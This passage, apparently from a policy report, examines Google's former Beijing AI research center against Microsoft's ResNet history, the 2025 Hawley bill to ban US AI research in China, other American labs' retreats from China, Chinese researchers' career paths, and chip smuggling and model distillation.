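Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing offers a much fuller record of what can happen to research and researchers. In MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019), Sheehan traced the laboratory's most famous paper, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced a method known as ResNet. It was cited 25,256 times between 2014 and July 2019, making it the most cited paper of that period in any academic field.

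A neural network passes data through a series of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. More layers should let it recognize more complicated patterns, but very deep networks had proved hard to train and often performed worse than shallower ones. ResNet adds shortcuts that take the input to a small group of layers and add it to what those layers compute. If the input is x, the group's output becomes F(x) + x, so the layers only have to learn F(x), the correction to x. Where no correction is needed, they can learn to make F(x) close to zero, and the data passes through almost unchanged. Researchers could then stack many more layers without making the network perform worse.

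The team won two major image-recognition contests with the method in 2015 and put the paper online immediately after one of them, ImageNet. Competitors adopted the method quickly, so Microsoft's head start was probably short. By 2017 the method was a core part of AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that taught itself to play.

All four authors had studied at universities in mainland China or Hong Kong, and none appears to have lived or worked elsewhere before the paper. They all later left Microsoft. Kaiming He, the lead author, joined Facebook's AI laboratory in California in 2016. Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, a self-driving car company in Beijing. Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun went to Megvii, a Chinese computer vision company that the US government put on a trade blacklist in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang.

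An American laboratory in Beijing thus helped a company that served the Chinese state, through an open paper and two ordinary career moves. Sheehan explains this without invoking theft or a party cell. The harm he describes is surveillance, and his account does not extend to the PLA. Facebook, Megvii, Momenta and everyone else who used the method shared the gains.

### What would have happened without the laboratory

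Sheehan then asked what would have happened if American officials had forced Microsoft to close the laboratory in 2012, when Sun and He had worked together for three years. They might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle and published ResNet from there, in which case Sun might have stayed with American employers and never joined Megvii. They might equally have joined the Institute of Deep Learning that the Chinese search company Baidu founded in 2013, and probably still have published. Or they might have joined a government or military-affiliated laboratory that kept the method secret, which would have been worse for the United States than what happened.

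Sheehan did not claim to know which was most likely. He was more confident that China's AI industry would have developed significantly later if Microsoft had never opened the laboratory in 1998, because the laboratory trained so many of the industry's future leaders. Its alumni included Baidu's president and Alibaba's chief technology officer.

That history is hard to apply to Google. Microsoft's laboratory had been running for 17 years when it produced ResNet, and Sheehan picked the ResNet paper because it was the most cited of all. Google's center lasted about two years and has no known result of comparable importance. When it opened, China already had strong AI companies of its own. A month after the launch, Sheehan wrote that China's own experts and security services already had the tools for a comprehensive surveillance state, whatever happened at the center.

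The comparison is most useful for thinking about the center's staff. Google may have hired people who would otherwise have gone to Baidu or Tencent, keeping them away from Chinese employers for a while. It may also have kept in Beijing good researchers who would otherwise have moved to California, as Kaiming He did. The two possibilities have opposite implications for the PLA. Choosing between them would require knowing whom the center hired, what other offers they had and where they went afterward, and Google has published none of this.

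## How the case is used in disputes over American AI research in China

The dispute over Google's center was part of a larger argument about whether American companies should do AI research in China. Some people want to end such research, while others would restrict only particular partners, subjects or transfers of technology. A third group would keep most ties, arguing that published results are available in China anyway and that the United States gains talented researchers.

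### Ending the research

Peter Thiel, a technology investor who co-founded PayPal, made the best-known case against the center. In July 2019 he called Google "seemingly treasonous" and wanted the FBI and the CIA to investigate its work in China, according to Business Insider. Thiel sat on the board of Facebook, one of Google's competitors. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that Google called the allegations baseless and questioned his motives. On 16 July President Trump praised Thiel on Twitter and promised his administration would "take a look".

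After a short review, the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, told CNBC on 24 July that he and the president "did diligence on this issue" and that they knew of no area where Google's work with the Chinese government raised concerns. The announcement of the Beijing center had helped draw the Treasury's interest, according to Government Executive's *When Trump Threatens Google, Here’s What He Doesn’t Get* (2019).

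Mnuchin cleared Google of less than he seemed to. Gulf Times' *Trump warns Google* reported that he and Trump had both talked to Google's chief executive, who assured them that the work was "very, very limited", so Mnuchin's conclusion rested at least partly on the company's word. His conclusion also concerned only work with the government, which left open whether the PLA gained indirectly. South China Morning Post's *US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin seemingly defuses Donald Trump’s ‘treason’ probe threat* reported that Mnuchin said the work was limited to "open-source" efforts, which fits free software such as TensorFlow better than a basic research group. Two days later Trump wrote that there "may or may not be National Security concerns" about Google and China, but offered no evidence of any.

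Thiel (2019) argued in a New York Times essay on 1 August, *Good for Google, Bad for America*, that AI is a military technology because even its mundane uses, such as computer vision and data analysis, are valuable to an army. He therefore called it "shocking" that Google had started an AI laboratory in China while ending an AI contract with the Pentagon. He quoted the former defense secretary Ash Carter as saying that people working in China "don't know whether you're working on a project for the military or not".

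Carter's remark is the best argument for a complete ban. If a company can't find out where its research will end up, it can't reliably separate safe projects from dangerous ones. Thiel went further and wrote that military-civil fusion "mandates that all research done in China be shared" with the PLA. This overstates the strategy, which is for the military to draw on civilian technology, and he quoted no clause that imposes such a duty. He named no research from the center, and his only evidence about it was Fei-Fei Li's statements about its purpose.

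In January 2025, Senator Hawley, who had questioned Dunford in 2019, proposed a ban on American AI research in China. His office's statement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), presented the bill as a response to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose low-cost AI model had just caused a sharp fall in American technology stocks. Neither the statement nor the bill mentions Google, but the bill would have made the company's Beijing center illegal.

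The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would forbid any "United States person" to intentionally conduct AI research or development, including basic research, within China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The term covers American companies and anything they control. A company that broke the rule could be fined up to $100 million and would lose its federal contracts and licenses. An individual could be fined up to $1 million. The bill would also ban imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China, so Google couldn't have brought the center's work back to California.

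Under the new chapter of criminal law, "Research and development that benefits the People's Republic of China", a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that anyone in China had benefited. A conviction therefore wouldn't depend on what reached the PLA or how, questions that Dunford's testimony left open.

*The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) is the most detailed reply. Both writers work at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ritwik Gupta also works at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office. They argued that the bill defines AI so broadly that it covers nearly all software. The import ban would cover standard tools such as PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks, because engineers at Chinese organizations have contributed code to them. The export ban could apply to an American researcher who posts code online if a Chinese university downloads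 it.

Gupta and Reddie also warned that the bill would shut off research that American companies own. Microsoft's Asian laboratory, for example, produced the Swin Transformer, an image-recognition model that won the best paper award at a leading conference. They blamed this on the bill's investment ban, but that ban covers only stakes in Chinese entities that do AI work and also assist military-civil fusion, help develop surveillance, or are implicated in human rights abuses. The bill's separate ban on research within China would close an American-owned laboratory there, whatever it studied.

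The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. In August 2026 the legislative tracker PolicyRisk still listed it as "Introduced". It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

### Other American laboratories in China

A ban in 2019 would have closed several laboratories besides Google's. Heston and Zwetsloot (2020), in *Mapping U.S. Multinationals’ Global AI R&D Activity*, counted 62 AI laboratories belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft as of October 2019. About six of them, or 10 percent, were in China. Google had 23 laboratories worldwide, more than any of the other three companies.

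The true number in China was higher. Heston and Zwetsloot, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found no public AI labs at Amazon, although its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, had announced one in Shanghai in 2018. They left out Apple because it doesn't discuss where it does AI research.

Fei-Fei Li said in 2017 that Google chose Beijing for access to talent, which appeared to be the main reason companies put AI laboratories abroad. The center's focus on basic research was less typical. About 85 percent of the laboratories in North America and Europe did some basic research, while a large majority of those elsewhere concentrated on applied research or development.

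The AWS laboratory is the closest match. It was small and never disclosed its headcount, according to TechNode's *Amazon to shut down Shanghai AI research lab amid US-China tensions* (2025), but it left a clearer record than Google's center. Its researchers worked on graph neural networks, which learn from data about connected things, such as the members of a social network, and contributed to the Deep Graph Library, a free software package.

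Amazon closed its Shanghai AI laboratory in July 2025. It was AWS's last AI laboratory outside the United States, according to Caixin's *Amazon to Shut Down Shanghai AI Lab Amid Strategic Shift* (2025). Wang Minjie, a scientist there, wrote on WeChat that the reason was a "strategic adjustment" between China and the United States. Amazon's spokesman instead described a "difficult business decision to eliminate some roles" across AWS, and said the cuts were needed so that the company could keep investing and hiring. He did not directly confirm the closure, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Amazon shuts down Shanghai AI lab* (2025). Both explanations could be true, since AWS was cutting jobs elsewhere at the time.

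Microsoft has reduced its research in China without leaving. It considered closing its Asian laboratory but decided to move some of the top researchers instead, according to two people cited in *Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window open*, a 2026 Reuters report in The Standard. TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023) reported that the company was already applying for visas to send Beijing researchers to a new laboratory in Vancouver. Microsoft said the purpose was to collaborate more closely with its engineers there. It has since opened laboratories in Singapore and Tokyo, but Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* still lists Beijing and Shanghai.

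IBM went further and closed its research and development in China in 2025, according to *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. The paper's figures also show that the retreat of these laboratories is not typical of all American research in China. Annual research and development spending by American companies' affiliates there rose from just over $3 billion in 2014 to nearly $7 billion in 2023. Those figures cover every industry, from cars to finance, and end before the recent closures.

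Google was early to leave. The other companies left or cut back under political pressure that had grown a great deal since 2019, and no source attributes their decisions to Dunford's charge or to what happened at Google.

### Restricting partners, subjects and transfers

A narrower approach would leave American laboratories in China open but control whom they work with, what they study and what technology they can use. Elsa Kania had suggested something similar in 2019 when she urged Americans to choose their Chinese partners carefully.

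The best argument for this approach is that it targets the contacts most likely to help the PLA. A rule against joint work with military universities, for instance, would have covered the collaborations between Google employees and PLA scientists that Alex Joske described. One of those collaborations was at Princeton, so closing every American laboratory in China would not have stopped it.

Heston and Zwetsloot also used the Google case cautiously. They quoted only the weaker of Dunford's two claims, that Google's work was "indirectly benefiting the Chinese military," as an example of the risks of research abroad, and noted that Google and Microsoft disputed such claims. They weighed these risks against the gains in talent and ideas, and concluded that policymakers needed better data on where companies work and what they do there.

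Microsoft already follows a version of this policy. Its president, Brad Smith, told American lawmakers in 2023 that the company does no research in China on quantum computing or other sensitive technologies. US export controls on chips and AI models also keep its engineers there from using some of the most advanced technology, according to The Standard.

Neither these export controls nor the Biden administration's restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI have forced Microsoft to close its Beijing laboratory, so the rules evidently don't forbid wholly owned research laboratories outright. But Microsoft's laboratory is much older than the rules, and its survival is weak evidence of how they would apply to a new one. A company that opened a center like Google's might need a license for the chips or models its researchers used, or face limits on what they could develop.

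Critics on both sides doubt that such distinctions work in practice. Those who accept Carter's argument will say that a company can't know which partners are safe. Matt Sheehan, who favors keeping many ties, doubted in 2018 that Google could keep the center's research contained. The spread of ResNet from image recognition to Go supports his view.

Restrictions can also push researchers toward Chinese employers. In 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a move to the United States or one of three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted, according to The Standard's sources. Many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do advanced research and stay close to their families. They may have had several reasons for leaving, but their choices are a reason to doubt that staff would follow a laboratory out of China.

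### Keeping most ties

Sheehan has made the clearest argument for keeping most research ties. He said in an interview in *AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023) that a capable researcher anywhere with enough data and computing power can reproduce a machine-learning result once the paper is online. Cutting ties therefore doesn't keep published results from Chinese researchers, and this argument applies well to Google's center.

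It applies less well to companies that have stopped publishing. The same interview discussed a warning from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the industry might soon have to stop sharing results openly because of "people who are reading but not contributing". When a company keeps its best methods secret, the people who know them, and where those people work, matter more.

ITIF argues more broadly for keeping American companies in China, saying that research centers there give them access to Chinese talent and can serve as an "offramp" for the best researchers to leave the Chinese system and work for the West. But ITIF cites reports that Silicon Valley has become less attractive to Chinese researchers, and concludes that American companies need to be in China to hire them. If fewer researchers want to move, the offramp is less useful. The remaining benefit is that some work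 for American employers in China, at least until a Chinese company hires them away.

ITIF concedes that some American investment in China trained engineers who now compete with American businesses. Former staff of Microsoft's laboratory, for example, include senior leaders at DeepSeek and SenseTime.

The best recent data on talent come from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) began with a sample of 675 researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS 2019, one of the most selective AI conferences. They used the country of each researcher's undergraduate degree as a rough indicator of origin. By this measure, 100 were Chinese researchers working at American institutions in 2019.

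Sheehan and Zhuang then found that in 2025, 87 of those 100 people were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of those still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. This is good evidence against the fear that the United States trains China's best AI researchers only for them to go home.

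The average doesn't show how much a few people can matter. One of the ten who left, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download and run. Fewer researchers also appear to be coming to the United States in the first place. The share of researchers working at American institutions fell from 59 percent in the 2019 sample to 42 percent in a similar sample from 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent.

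The study supports letting Chinese researchers come to the United States and stay, but it provides less evidence about laboratories in China. Everyone in the group of 100 had already moved to America, whereas Google's center hired people to work in Beijing.

### Chips, unreleased models and copying

Google's Beijing center was set up to do basic research for publication, but today's rivalry is mostly about other things. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at the Georgetown center where Heston and Zwetsloot did their count, testified to a commission that advises Congress. His testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026), dealt with smuggled chips, stolen software and the copying of American models, and didn't mention Google's Beijing laboratory.

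Secrecy has given China more to gain from theft. Lohn gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities that the company had not released to the public. He said that if China wanted to know what Mythos could do, "they have to steal it". A thief might want the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. The training methods would also be valuable, including know-how that engineers carry in their heads.

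That last item most closely links the old dispute to the new one. An American laboratory in Beijing whose staff had access to unreleased models or secret training methods would pose a greater risk than a group that published its work. It is not known how much access Google gave the center's researchers, so the case can't show how well a company would protect such secrets there. A researcher in California can also take the same know-how to a new job. Lohn recommended attracting and keeping foreign researchers, and making government support for AI companies conditional on their ability to protect their technology.

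Inspectors can trace and seize chips, unlike published papers, which can be copied endlessly. Lohn said that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of AI chips that the United States restricts, and he called for more money for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls.

Technology now flows in both directions, whereas the 2019 debate was almost entirely about what China could take from Google. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American startups build on Chinese models such as Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. A ban on importing Chinese AI, like the one in Hawley's bill, would also take useful tools away from American companies.

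Google's position has also changed. According to Lohn, its parent company, Alphabet, has joined OpenAI and Anthropic in accusing China of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Lohn said it was uncertain whether existing American law prohibits this. Distillation does not require a laboratory in Beijing, because a developer can get the model's answers over the internet.
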